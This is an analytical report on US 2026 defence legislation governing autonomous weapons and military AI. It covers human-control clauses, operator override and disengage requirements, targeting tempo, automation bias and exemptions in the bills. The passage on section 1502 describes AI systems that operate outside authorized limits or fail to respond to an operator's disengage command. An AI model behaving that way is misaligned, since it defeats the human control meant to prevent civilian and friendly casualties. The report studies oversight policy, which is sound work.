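The House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 draft, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, contains the order in section 1513. That section apparently became section 1524 before the floor debate, and members may have changed some of the wording. The committee released the draft ten days before the presidential memorandum of 5 June, so Congress and the White House were separately asking for a new directive.

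Under the order, the new policies would have to govern weapons and also AI that may "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. Maven would clearly qualify even when it only proposes targets, a use the Senate's section 1647 might not cover.

The draft would require the Secretary of Defense to give Congress an assessment of each of eight matters. The department would sort systems into categories, partly by how serious the consequences of their use could be, and then decide what approval and oversight each category needs. Testing and training would have to match the risk. The assessment would also cover records that allow officials to trace what a system did, and regular reviews of systems already approved.

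The draft's wording on human intervention, "realistic and combat-effective requirements for operator intervention, override mechanisms, and operational resilience", favours the armed forces' practical needs. For example, engineers could fit a second radio to a drone that has to fly through heavy jamming, so that an operator can still stop it, but the radio adds weight and its signals might reveal where the drone is. The draft would allow the Pentagon to decide that this override is not combat-effective and leave it out, or to decide that a drone nobody can stop is too dangerous to use.

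Two of the eight matters concern speed. The first is how to field a system rapidly after material changes to its software, models or data, the problem Wood and Hamilton raised about retrained weapons. The Senate bill addresses the safety side of this problem by requiring testers to check that later changes have not weakened critical features.

The second is what precautions and notifications should apply to systems with "conditional or temporary" permission for use. Such permission could let troops use a weapon in one region while testing continued elsewhere. The current directive allows senior review to be waived in urgent cases, and the draft does not specify whether conditional permission would replace that waiver or add to it.

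The section would not require the Pentagon to pause current operations or programmes while it worked on the new policy. The Secretary would report on progress 180 days after enactment and brief the defence committees within 30 days of finishing. Reports would then follow at least twice a year until the end of 2032, listing the systems and uses reviewed and whether the Pentagon had approved, restricted or suspended them or ordered further review.

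### Why a policy differs from a statute

Suppose a military service wants to field a drone that nobody can communicate with after launch. Under the Senate bill, the Secretary would be legally required to keep a means of deactivating deployed systems. Unless the bill's qualifiers exempted the drone, the Secretary would have to ask Congress to change the law. Under the House bill, the Secretary could allow the drone by writing a policy that permits such drones under certain conditions and explaining the reasoning to the committees.

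A policy is also easier to undo than a statute. A future Secretary could replace a strict directive with a lax one and would only have to notify the defence committees, whereas changing a statute takes another act of Congress. The department can also write whatever waivers it likes into its own policy, but it can waive a statute only where Congress has allowed it.

The House approach has practical advantages. The Pentagon can revise its test standards much faster than Congress could amend a statute, so it can keep up if a supplier changes the model inside a weapon every few months. Officials can also set requirements that depend on classified facts about a weapon's performance.

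The House and Senate bills are closer on human judgment than they look. The Senate bill requires "appropriate levels" of judgment without defining them, so the Pentagon would decide what is appropriate under either bill. The bills differ more on specific duties, such as the Senate's twelve test requirements and three-year limit on approvals. The House bill would let the Pentagon adopt these but would not require it to.

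The House draft does require the new policies to comply with federal law and with "applicable Department policies and regulations". The requirement to follow department policies is weak, since the department can rewrite most of them too. The requirement to follow federal law would have mattered a great deal if the negotiators had kept both chambers' provisions, because the statute would then have set a minimum and the directive would have filled in the details.

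### Systems that ignore a command to stop

The June version of the House bill, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would put a control on AI directly into law. Section 1502 would create a department-wide programme for reporting AI incidents, defined to include a system operating outside its authorized limits and one that "fails to respond to an operator disengage command".

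An official would decide whether each incident called for a response locally, by the programme concerned or across the whole department. For incidents in the last and most serious group, the Pentagon would have to write a plan to correct the fault and confirm that any fixes were in place "before continued operational use". If a fault in shared software made several types of drone ignore an order to break off, this rule could keep them out of action until engineers had repaired it, but only if the official had put the incident in that group.

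The section does not require a weapon to have a disengage command. A drone designed without one could still cause an incident by straying outside its authorized area, but not by failing to respond to a disengage command. The Senate bill does require a means of deactivation, so the two provisions would work better together.

The programme would protect service members, civilian employees and contractors who report problems in good faith. Its yearly reports to Congress, from 2027 to 2031, would have to describe each incident that killed or injured a member of the US armed forces, with an assessment of the cause. The section does not require the same for civilian casualties, which might appear only in the totals and the summary of trends.

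The June version also includes a pilot programme on technology to verify that a person authorized "consequential actions" and to identify that person. It could presumably help investigators establish that a particular officer, rather than software or an intruder using the officer's account, had approved a strike.

### What members added on the floor

The House debated the bill on 21 and 22 July. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Floor Amendment Tracker* summarises 320 amendments, and none of the summaries describes a rule on human control of weapons. Representatives Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs and Foushee had introduced their separate bill on human authority less than a week earlier, but no listed amendment matches it. Barrett's amendment dealt with a system that prevents aircraft collisions.

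A member may still have proposed such a rule. The House debates only the amendments its Rules Committee allows, and the tracker's numbering suggests that members had submitted nearly 1,400.

The amendment most relevant to human control came from André Carson, a Democrat from Indiana. It would require the Pentagon to publish an unclassified summary of each twice-yearly report on its autonomy policy, "to the maximum extent practicable". The public might learn how many weapons the department had approved or restricted, though officials could withhold much of the information as classified.

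Several other amendments would promote autonomous systems:

- **Low-cost weapons:** Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, proposed that the Pentagon develop cheap weapons and move them into production. Her list includes autonomous systems and loitering munitions, which circle an area before they attack. The Senate's similar section 212 does not mention autonomy.
- **Plug-in autonomy:** Don Davis, a North Carolina Democrat, asked for a report on speeding up the purchase of cheap autonomy modules that fit many kinds of small drone.
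- **Faster testing:** Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, wanted the Pentagon to tell Congress which laws it would need to change to test unmanned systems faster in special flight corridors.
- **Drones that fly with fighters:** Frank Lucas, an Oklahoma Republican, proposed a statement that the Pentagon should prioritise funding so that it has a basic force of these aircraft by the end of fiscal year 2028.

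Davis's amendment only requires a report, but it bears directly on how officials classify weapons. Its summary refers to the "targeting layer", meaning software that deals with targets and not just with flying the drone. A service could add such a module to a remotely piloted drone, which might then be able to select targets itself. Reviewers would need to know what each module added, since the airframe would look the same.

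The House agreed to all five of these amendments by voice vote, as part of large packages. There is no record of how individual members voted, and approval of a package is weak evidence of support for any one item in it. The House used the same procedure to adopt an amendment by Ralph Norman of South Carolina that would end every pilot programme in the bill within two years, including the one on human authorization.

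The final vote is also a poor guide to opinion on autonomous weapons. The committee approved the bill 44 to 12, but the full House passed it by only 216 to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). E&E News' *House passes NDAA with energy, minerals language* attributed the loss of Democratic support to the bill's cost during the war with Iran and to conservative amendments.

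### What the negotiators had to work with

The full Senate had not voted on its committee's bill when the House passed H.R. 8800. On 14 July the majority leader tried to start debate, but the vote to proceed was 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes required. In December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) described the negotiated text as a product of the bill it had reported in June and the bill the House had passed in July. The Senate's position on human control therefore came from a committee, and other senators had not had the usual chance to amend it on the floor.

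The committee's chairman, Roger Wicker, and its senior Democrat, Jack Reed, released the negotiated text. Reed had co-sponsored the bill from which much of section 1647 came, so the provision had an advocate in a strong position, but that does not show that the provision is in the final text.

### The drone and autonomy provisions that remain

The table compares the headings in the first two titles of the negotiated text, which cover procurement and research, with the corresponding parts of the earlier bills. The headings are as published by the U.S. House of Representatives. Where a heading remains, negotiators kept the subject but may have rewritten the duties under it.

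| Negotiated text | Subject | Earlier version | Change in the heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 113 | Standards for autonomous weapons against small drones | House section 111 | None |
| Section 155 | Framework to make certain small drones work together | Probably House section 165 | "Framework" replaces standards for a common operating system |
| Section 225 | Test and training corridors for small drones | House section 221 | None |
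| Section 226 | Autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels | House section 222 | None |
| Section 227 | Low-cost weapons, from development to production | Senate section 212 and Stefanik's amendment | Closely follows the summary of Stefanik's amendment |
| Section 241 | Plan and report on drone-centred formations | House section 253 | Drops "experimental"; adds a report and "autonomous capabilities" |

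Section 113 calls for standards for "networked, autonomous, kinetic capabilities" to protect against small drones. Kinetic weapons, such as guns and interceptors, physically destroy a drone instead of jamming it. In a network, a radar on one vehicle can direct a gun on another.

It is unclear from the heading whether the standards would include a role for the operator. Many of these weapons would not be subject to the stricter rules anyway, because both the directive and the Senate's section 1647 exempt supervised defensive weapons. The main dangers to people are falling debris and a weapon misidentifying a friendly helicopter as a hostile drone.

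Section 226 concerns "operational autonomy" for uncrewed surface vessels. This probably means navigating and carrying out a mission without constant instructions from shore, which is separate from the power to use force. A vessel could cross an ocean and avoid other ships by itself but still need a person's approval for every shot, or it might carry no weapons at all. The heading does not mention weapons, so readers cannot tell from it what level of human control the section requires.

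Section 241 requires a plan and a report on reconnaissance and security units built around drones. Reconnaissance units find the enemy, and security units protect a larger force from surprise. The House had asked for a plan to establish and evaluate experimental formations. The new heading doesn't mention establishing them, which may mean the Pentagon would only have to study the idea. The added words "autonomous capabilities" may come from another House section, on a plan for testing autonomous systems in the role of the A-10 attack aircraft.

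Section 227 matters most for the number of weapons. Its heading shows that negotiators kept a programme for cheap weapons, but not whether they accepted Stefanik's additional requirements for buying and maintaining autonomous systems.

The House's pilot programme on human authorization no longer appears among the research provisions. Negotiators may have dropped it, moved it to another title or merged it with something else.

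### The human-judgment clause

The main clauses on the human role compare as follows. The House wording is from the May draft.

| Version | Wording | Who would set the details |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee bill, section 1647 | Personnel must "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" and "consistently monitor" AI-enabled autonomous weapons | Congress sets the duty; the Pentagon decides what is appropriate |
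| House bill, section 1513, later apparently 1524 | "realistic and combat-effective requirements for operator intervention, override mechanisms, and operational resilience" | The Pentagon, in a revised directive |
| Negotiated text | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

The procurement and research titles of the negotiated text contain no heading on human judgment in the use of force. This doesn't show that negotiators removed the Senate's rules, because neither chamber had put its main rules in those titles. Section 1647 was in Title XVI of the Senate bill, and the House's order was in Title XV of its bill.

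It is therefore unclear whether the negotiators kept, softened or dropped the Senate's duty to monitor weapons, its definition of ultimate human responsibility, its tests and senior reviews, or its three prohibitions. It is also unclear what they did with the clause on crises, the House's order to rewrite the directive, and the House's programme for AI incidents. The same is true of several provisions that promote wider use, including the "maximize uses" passage, the robotics command, the doctrine for autonomous units and the system for deploying AI agents.

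Section 5 of the negotiated text refers to a joint explanatory statement. Such statements usually record which chamber proposed each disputed provision and whether the final text includes, changes or omits it. An explicit entry on section 1647 would be better evidence of what happened to it than a missing heading, since negotiators often renumber or divide sections.

Besides choosing one chamber's approach, the negotiators could have combined a short legal duty of human judgment with the House's order for a detailed policy, turned the Senate's rules into a reporting requirement, or dropped both provisions. Dropping both would leave the law much as it was at the start of 2026.

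### Where the bill stands

Early coverage of the negotiated text focused on other matters. The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) reported that the text authorizes $1.141 trillion, including $60 billion for ships, and sets no limits on the war with Iran. On 9 December, Myers's *Congress is putting Iran war and counter-cartel oversight, and more, into law* (2026) presented the text as an attempt to rein in Hegseth. The article's description still called it the "latest NDAA draft".

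The published version had no bill number yet, and both chambers must still vote on it before it can go to the President. Members will have to accept or reject a very large package that also contains State Department, intelligence, water and forestry legislation. In the Senate, supporters may again need 60 votes to end debate, ten more than they had in July.

According to the Congressional Research Service, defence authorization acts since fiscal year 1977 have become law an average of 45 days after the start of the fiscal year. By 8 December, 68 days of fiscal year 2027 had passed.

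## Where do the duty of human control and the push for wider use conflict?

Human control requires time, a working connection to the weapon, thorough tests and people who pay attention. All become harder to provide as the armed forces use more autonomous weapons and AI, work faster and face enemy interference. How much harder depends on the kind of weapon and how many people the armed forces assign to the work.

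### How long a person has for each target

The clearest figures on speed come from the 2026 war with Iran, but they concern AI-aided targeting, in which software helps people find and choose targets, rather than autonomous weapons. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that the user of Maven selects an aircraft or other asset and then orders the strike, which keeps a human in the loop.

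US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Just Security, or one every 86 seconds. In a sworn statement, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave a figure of 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or one every 2.9 minutes. He also told a conference that the forces had used Maven for strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense, or one every 4.2 minutes.

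Stanley made the sworn statement to help the government get a lawsuit dismissed, Air Force Times reported. The suit concerned a Mississippi power plant, owned by Elon Musk, that supplies the data centres behind the chatbot Grok, so the government had a reason to stress how useful Grok was. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* quotes a passage in which Stanley credits Maven with enabling the 2,000 strikes, which leaves Grok's contribution unclear.

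None of these intervals is the time a person had to review a target, because many people can review targets at once. The table is based on the assumption that reviewers work around the clock and that one person reviews each target.

| Reviewers working at once | 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 2,000 targets in 96 hours | 13,000 targets in 38 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 2.9 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
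| 5 | 7 minutes | 14 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 58 minutes | 84 minutes |
| 100 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 7 hours |

Twenty people would have had about 29 minutes for each of the first day's targets. If an analyst, a lawyer and an officer each had to check every target, that would have left less than ten minutes per check.

According to Just Security, the first day's total was ten times what the forces could process before they had Maven. At the earlier pace, twenty reviewers would have had almost five hours for each target. Unless the number of reviewers grows with the number of targets, the time for each target shrinks in proportion. None of the 2026 bills sets a ratio of reviewers to targets.

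The figures do not prove that anyone rushed. Planners can review fixed targets such as air bases months before a war, so the number of strikes in an hour may reveal little about how many decisions people made in that hour. More staff can also allow more time for each review. Checking 1,000 targets for half an hour each takes 500 hours of work, which 21 people on duty at once could finish in a day, or about 63 people in eight-hour shifts. The US armed forces could do that if they had enough qualified analysts. But a file reviewed early can go out of date, as the reports about the Minab school strike suggest.

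For fixed targets, the conflict over speed is largely about staffing. It is harder to resolve for moving targets and for large groups of weapons. Extra staff cannot help when a target is about to disappear. The crew of a mobile missile launcher, for example, may fire and drive off within minutes. Autonomous weapons also attack without first requesting approval. An operator who supervises 20 drones has an average of three minutes an hour for each, and any of them can attack while the operator is attending to another.

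### Supervising a weapon that the enemy has cut off

Jamming is one of the main military reasons for giving drones more autonomy, but it also breaks the connection a supervisor needs. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in *Meatgrinder* (2023) that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month while Russian jammers covered much of the front.

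Kateryna Bondar reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. To get ten hits, a unit would need 50 to 100 drones without it but only about 13 to 15 with it. These are wartime estimates, not results from a controlled trial, but even a much smaller gain would matter to a unit short of drones and pilots. A law that required an unbroken link to every drone would remove much of this advantage.

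However, much of the gain does not depend on letting the machine choose what to attack. Many of these drones are semi-autonomous. The pilot picks out a vehicle on the screen, and the software steers the drone through the last stretch of the flight, where jamming is often worst.

Both armies also fly drones that unroll a thin fibre-optic cable behind them. Radio jamming has no effect on the cable, so the pilot can watch and steer until impact. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag on trees, but it lets a unit overcome jamming while increasing human control.

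The conflict remains for weapons that search for targets far behind enemy lines. No cable reaches that far, radio contact may fail, and nobody knows at launch exactly where the targets are. Suppose a commander sends out a drone at noon to spend two hours hunting for missile launchers within a set area. At ten past twelve, the commander learns that a convoy of refugees is heading into the area. The limits on time and place still apply, but if the enemy is jamming the link, nobody can call the drone back during the remaining 110 minutes.

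Engineers can shorten that period by making the drone return or destroy itself after a few minutes without contact. But an enemy could then defeat the drone just by jamming it, which is the problem autonomy was meant to solve. An enemy who learned to imitate the stop command could also switch off a whole swarm. A commander has to choose between being able to stop this kind of weapon and being able to rely on it under jamming. The Senate committee's bill contains wording that supports either choice.

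### Faster fielding and a smaller test office

Congress and the Pentagon both want new weapons sooner. The Senate Appropriations Committee complained of "the lagging pace of acquisitions" in the explanatory statement for its 2027 spending bill. The House Armed Services Committee's summary of the House bill, *FY27 NDAA*, says the bill would speed up new technologies, including autonomous systems. Meanwhile, the operational test office, which would have to check many of these weapons, has become much smaller.

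Hegseth ordered the reduction in May 2025. In a memo quoted in Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader*, he argued that redundant functions in the office were affecting the department's ability to deploy the best systems rapidly. He limited the office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Hegseth estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

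The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The report's staffing table adds up to 89 authorized civilian posts in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026, so the department had restored about a quarter of the posts it cut. A letter from members of Congress, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), gives a higher starting figure of 126.

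The office also shortened the list of programmes it oversees, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO found that several factors contributed, so the staff cuts do not fully explain the reduction. On GAO's figures, there were about three programmes per civilian post before the cut and almost four in January 2026, if the list had not changed by then. That comparison understates the loss, because Hegseth also ended the office's contractor support. According to the letter, some remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in areas they did not know well.

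Oversight is thinnest for programmes on the Pentagon's faster routes, such as the "middle tier of acquisition", which lets programmes skip many of the usual steps. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of these middle-tier programmes. In February 2026 its oversight list included 15 of the roughly 110 programmes. The letter also cites a concern in GAO's report that the armed services might be using fast routes to avoid operational testing. A service that wanted an autonomous drone quickly would have good reason to consider such a route.

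The office may face more cuts, since the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes the two-thirds reduction that Liang reported. Section 904 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Secretary of Defense to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. A request with a cut of that size seems unlikely to meet this requirement, especially if the Senate committee's bill made the office responsible for testing every autonomous weapon that the bill covers. However, Congress can provide more money than the Pentagon requested.

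Hegseth's defenders can point out that slow testing also has drawbacks. Troops wait longer for a weapon they need, and the test results can go out of date. Daniel Patt, a defence analyst, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, an artillery shell guided by satellite signals, hit its targets about 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine began using it. Within weeks, Russian jamming had cut the rate to about 6 per cent. Tests before delivery could not have shown how well the shell would work two months later.

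That example supports testing more often, which takes more testers. According to the letter, a December 2025 GAO report recommended involving testers early and testing in rapid, repeated rounds, and the Pentagon had acted on none of the report's 13 recommendations by August. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, former senior officials said that Hegseth's plan could speed up fielding but might remove independent oversight. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* predicts that the Pentagon will waste far more on faulty weapons than it saves from the cuts.

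GAO warned that weapons might reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". There appears to be no public case of an autonomous weapon that failed because of the cuts, but outsiders would have trouble finding one. According to the letter, the Pentagon had removed all of the test office's unclassified annual reports from the office's website by the end of July 2026.

### A command that would both promote weapons and test them

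Section 917 of the U.S. Senate committee's bill would give the proposed robotics command, RASCOM, several roles that can conflict. It would write the requirements for what new systems must be able to do, buy limited numbers of robotic and autonomous systems, and act as their main operational tester.

As the tester, the commander would draw up test plans, set up test ranges and issue "independent reports" on the systems. Suppose RASCOM asked for a drone that could hunt for tanks in a forest, bought the first fifty and trained units to fly them. If the drone then mistook tractors for tanks, the same commander who had asked for it would have to report the failure.

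The independent test office would still oversee the programmes on its list, but it removed a net 92 programmes from that list in one year. Each removal would leave RASCOM solely responsible for more of the testing, except where section 1647 keeps the independent office responsible. The Pentagon's yearly reports on RASCOM would have to include any recommended "adjustments" to the protection for listed programmes, which could widen or narrow it.

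One can reasonably argue for letting the command test the weapons it uses, because its troops would suffer if a weapon failed and it would earn nothing from sales. The existing services also test their own weapons, but through agencies separate from the offices that buy them. Section 917 does not require a similar separation inside RASCOM. Congress could reduce the conflict by requiring it, or by leaving the final judgement on every weapon to the independent office.

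The bill's supporters present the command as a way to expand use of these systems. The Senate Armed Services Committee describes it as encouraging the Pentagon to "adopt the future of warfare". DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026) reports that the command's buying powers are meant to streamline delivery.

Some advocates of drones expect the opposite. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Letter on Robotic and Autonomous Command NDAA Provision* (2026) argues that RASCOM would slow unmanned systems down, because engineers should design them alongside the crewed aircraft, submarines and tanks they will work with. It also warns that a separate command would complicate decisions about who assigns tasks and targets. The association advocates for the Air Force, which would lose some control over its drones, so it has an interest in opposing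 the command. But unclear authority over targets would be a problem for both human control and speed.

### Checking advice that is usually right

A person with enough time, a working link and a well-tested system can still approve a bad target because of automation bias. Just Security cites reports that Israeli operators often treated Lavender's recommendations as if they were human decisions.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues measured the effect in a simulated drone mission, described in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its mark and had to decide whether it showed an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire. When the robot disagreed, they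 changed their minds more than half the time. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than chance. The participants were students and online volunteers, so trained soldiers might do better.

Studies of doctors suggest that expertise reduces automation bias but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced group rated about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from about 82 per cent to about 45 per cent.

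Training in AI may not be enough either. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Doctors who received chatbot advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases scored about 14 percentage points lower than those whose advice had no such errors.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports an earlier and much larger experiment on a military task. Michael Horowitz, who had been in charge of the Pentagon's autonomy policy, and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this overtrust levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course could therefore make some operators worse by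 giving them confidence in the system before they understand how it fails.

Suppose that software mislabelled 20 of 1,000 targets in a day, and that reviewers did as well as the most experienced radiologists did when given wrong suggestions. They would catch 9 of the mistakes and miss 11. This is only an illustration, since checking radar images differs from reading breast scans, but it shows how a human check can be worth having and still miss more than half of the errors.

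Supporters of wider use can fairly object that these experiments contain far more bad advice than a good system would give. If software is right 98 times in 100, accepting its advice is usually sensible, and a reviewer who often overruled it could make matters worse. People working without AI also misidentify targets, so the relevant comparison is between the errors people make with the software and without it, under the same conditions.

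If a system is very accurate, though, an operator who has approved 300 correct recommendations in a row will find it hard to look closely at the next one. Airports deal with a similar problem by adding false images of weapons to luggage scans to keep screeners alert and measure how many they miss. Commanders could similarly insert false targets into training exercises. The exercises on automation bias in section 1653 of the Senate committee's bill would be an obvious place to try this.

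### The argument that control helps adoption

Some people deny that the two aims conflict. Horowitz has long argued that armed forces have their own strong reasons to avoid unreliable weapons, which might miss the enemy or hit friendly troops. On this view, testing and human control persuade commanders to use a new weapon, so a law that requires both will lead to wider use.

The Patriot air-defence system provides some evidence for this. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that operators needed more involvement and control. The Army continued to use the Patriot widely. Senator Gallego's warning about autonomous weapons follows the same logic, since an accident that led the United States to lose an air base would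 also set back the programme that caused it.

Many of the 2026 proposals share this outlook. The Senate committee put "maximize uses" and "appropriate human oversight" in one sentence, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* describes lawmakers as trying to "both bound and bolster" military AI. Outside Congress, Allison McManus makes a related case in the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. She wants robust guardrails in the defence bill but does not ask the Pentagon to stop developing the technology.

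The argument is strongest where a failure would hurt the side using the weapon, because commanders have an immediate reason to care about friendly fire and failed missions. A weapon that destroys its targets but kills too many civilians nearby may still look effective to them, so self-interest protects civilians less than it protects troops. Armies under pressure also accept unreliable weapons if they are cheap. Ukrainian units kept flying drones that usually missed, because the hits were worth the cost.

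The cuts to the test office are further evidence against the idea that self-interest is enough. The Pentagon's leaders described the office as an obstacle to adoption, which they would have had little reason to do if they had believed that independent tests speed it up. A legal duty to test is more useful when the officials who want the weapon do not share Horowitz's view.

### Why others want a ban

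The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch want a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons that are designed to attack people or that operate without meaningful human control, and regulates the rest. A gun like the Phalanx, which fires at missiles, could remain lawful under such a treaty. Both groups reject the idea that better tests and controls could make all autonomous weapons acceptable.

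Their central objection is moral and does not depend on how often the weapons make mistakes. They argue that attacking people because they match a sensor profile reduces them to data, and that no machine can understand the value of the life it takes. They also expect flexible standards to weaken, because each country can call its own level of human judgment appropriate. If one country lets a single operator supervise twenty drones, its rivals will be tempted to try fifty.

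Defenders of these weapons answer that a soldier who fires artillery at a map reference does not weigh the life of each person there either, and that a more accurate weapon might kill fewer civilians. Existing warfare does often fall short of the moral standard, but that is a poor reason to abandon it. The public does not have the evidence to judge the claim about accuracy. The Pentagon has not published error rates for autonomous weapons in places with civilians, and only one of the separate bills of 2026 would require tests that cover such settings.

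A treaty banning autonomous weapons would also leave a large part of the problem unsolved. It would not cover Maven, so it would not have given anyone in the war with Iran more time to examine a target.

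## Which drafting techniques are used to fit control and wider use together?

Legislators who want both human control and more autonomous weapons usually require control but weaken the requirement with a qualifier, let officials choose how to meet it, exempt certain weapons or allow someone to waive it. The choice matters because a waiver normally needs a signature and a notice to Congress, while a weapon's designers can rely on a qualifier without telling anyone.

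### Qualifiers

The bill that Senator Kelly introduced in the U.S. Senate says the Secretary of Defense "shall" ensure that commanders and operators can exercise ultimate human responsibility. This main duty is unconditional, but the next subsection lists six design requirements for meeting it that apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". The requirements for supervision, a way to intervene and manual control under jamming also apply only "when appropriate given system design".

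The word "practicable" allows for physical limits. For example, radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so a law requiring constant supervision would rule out most armed drones that seek targets deep underwater.

The phrase about design is harder to defend because the subsection is meant to regulate design. Suppose engineers leave the radio receiver out of a small attack drone to save weight and money. Nobody can then supervise the drone in flight, and a lawyer could argue that supervision is not "appropriate" given its design. The engineers would have escaped the duty by leaving out the feature it requires. A phrase such as "when appropriate given the mission" would have tied the exception to something the engineers do not control.

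The main duty does not close this gap, because Kelly's definition of ultimate human responsibility contains the same phrase. Congress might not learn about the missing receiver either. The bill requires regular reports on the steps the Pentagon has taken to comply, but not a list of the features it has left out.

The bill from Senator Gillibrand's office also lets its requirements vary "as appropriate to the application". But an official at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must determine in writing that each high-consequence use meets them, so investigators would know who made the judgment.

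### A choice between kinds of control

Representative Beyer's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives requires "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for decisions to use a weapon for an intentionally lethal purpose. Offering these alternatives lets one sentence cover both a swarm attacking an airfield, where nobody could approve every strike, and a single drone following a car. But it also makes the loosest option the legal minimum for both.

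A unit with 20 drones and two operators has an obvious reason to choose oversight over approval, even when there is time to approve each strike. Drafters could keep both options but set conditions for each, such as requiring approval in towns and accepting oversight at sea. Amoroso and Tamburrini's "if-then" rules work this way.

### Exemptions for defence against incoming weapons

Axios reported that the House bill exempts missile defence systems. The bill's text also exempts any other defence system designed to "intercept, deflect, or engage missiles, munitions, or other weapons" used against the United States or its forces. The exemption covers every duty in the bill, including the duty to identify who is responsible for using force.

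The bill does not define "other weapons". An enemy drone would clearly count, but a howitzer shelling American troops might too. A drone built to hunt howitzers could then qualify as a defence system. Courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering things similar to those before it, which here would mean objects in flight, but the Pentagon would interpret the phrase before any court did.

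The bill's exemption also does not require human supervision or restrict the weapon to targets without people on board. The bill's rules would not have applied to the Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, because the batteries were part of a missile defence system.

Kelly's bill instead contains a rule of construction, under which nothing in the bill prohibits weapons "designed to intercept incoming threats where human supervision remains part of the operational design." The rule does not exempt these weapons from the bill's duties on training, records and incident reports. It may have little effect, because the bill's only real prohibition is on fielding uncertified weapons that can work without supervision. It could still allow a ship's gun to be fielded without a certificate if the gun normally has an operator but would keep firing if the operator left the console.

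U.S. Senator Schiff's bill has a narrower exemption. Supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed platforms against very fast or massed attacks can skip the senior review, but they still have to meet the design rules. They lose the exemption if their engagement zone includes "densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure". In that case the reviewers must certify that the weapon can tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects. A gun that shoots down drones could therefore go into service without senior review at a desert airfield but not at a busy port. The bill does not specify how many people make an area densely populated.

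The exemptions in the U.S. Senate committee's defence bill lift the "maximize uses" policy along with the duties of control and review. They do not mention the separate ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgment, so on a literal reading that ban would still cover an exempt weapon.

### Certification in place of a ban

Section 4 of Kelly's bill explicitly covers weapons "capable of independently selecting and engaging targets without human supervision". The Pentagon could field them if the director of the operational test office certified, among other things, that they allowed for ultimate human responsibility.

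A drone that can work unsupervised could still receive such a certificate if it also has a mode in which an operator watches it and can stop it. For a weapon with no such mode, the director could rely on the phrase "when appropriate given system design".

Certification requires someone outside the programme to assess the weapon, but much then depends on that one person, the director. The President appoints the director with the Senate's consent and can dismiss the director without it. The weapon must also meet "the reliability standards of the Department", which the department can lower.

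Gillibrand's bill starts with a ban and requires the Pentagon to justify each exception. To field a weapon outside the bill's list of permitted types, the Secretary would have to explain to Congress why semi-autonomous weapons, or others with a human in the loop, could not do the job. The request would also need a legal opinion from the department's general counsel on distinction and proportionality, and a plan to prevent "flash wars", presumably conflicts in which automated weapons escalate faster than people can react. Congress would then have to pass a law approving the weapon. Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to show that a weapon was safe and controllable, but not that its autonomy was necessary.

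### Waivers

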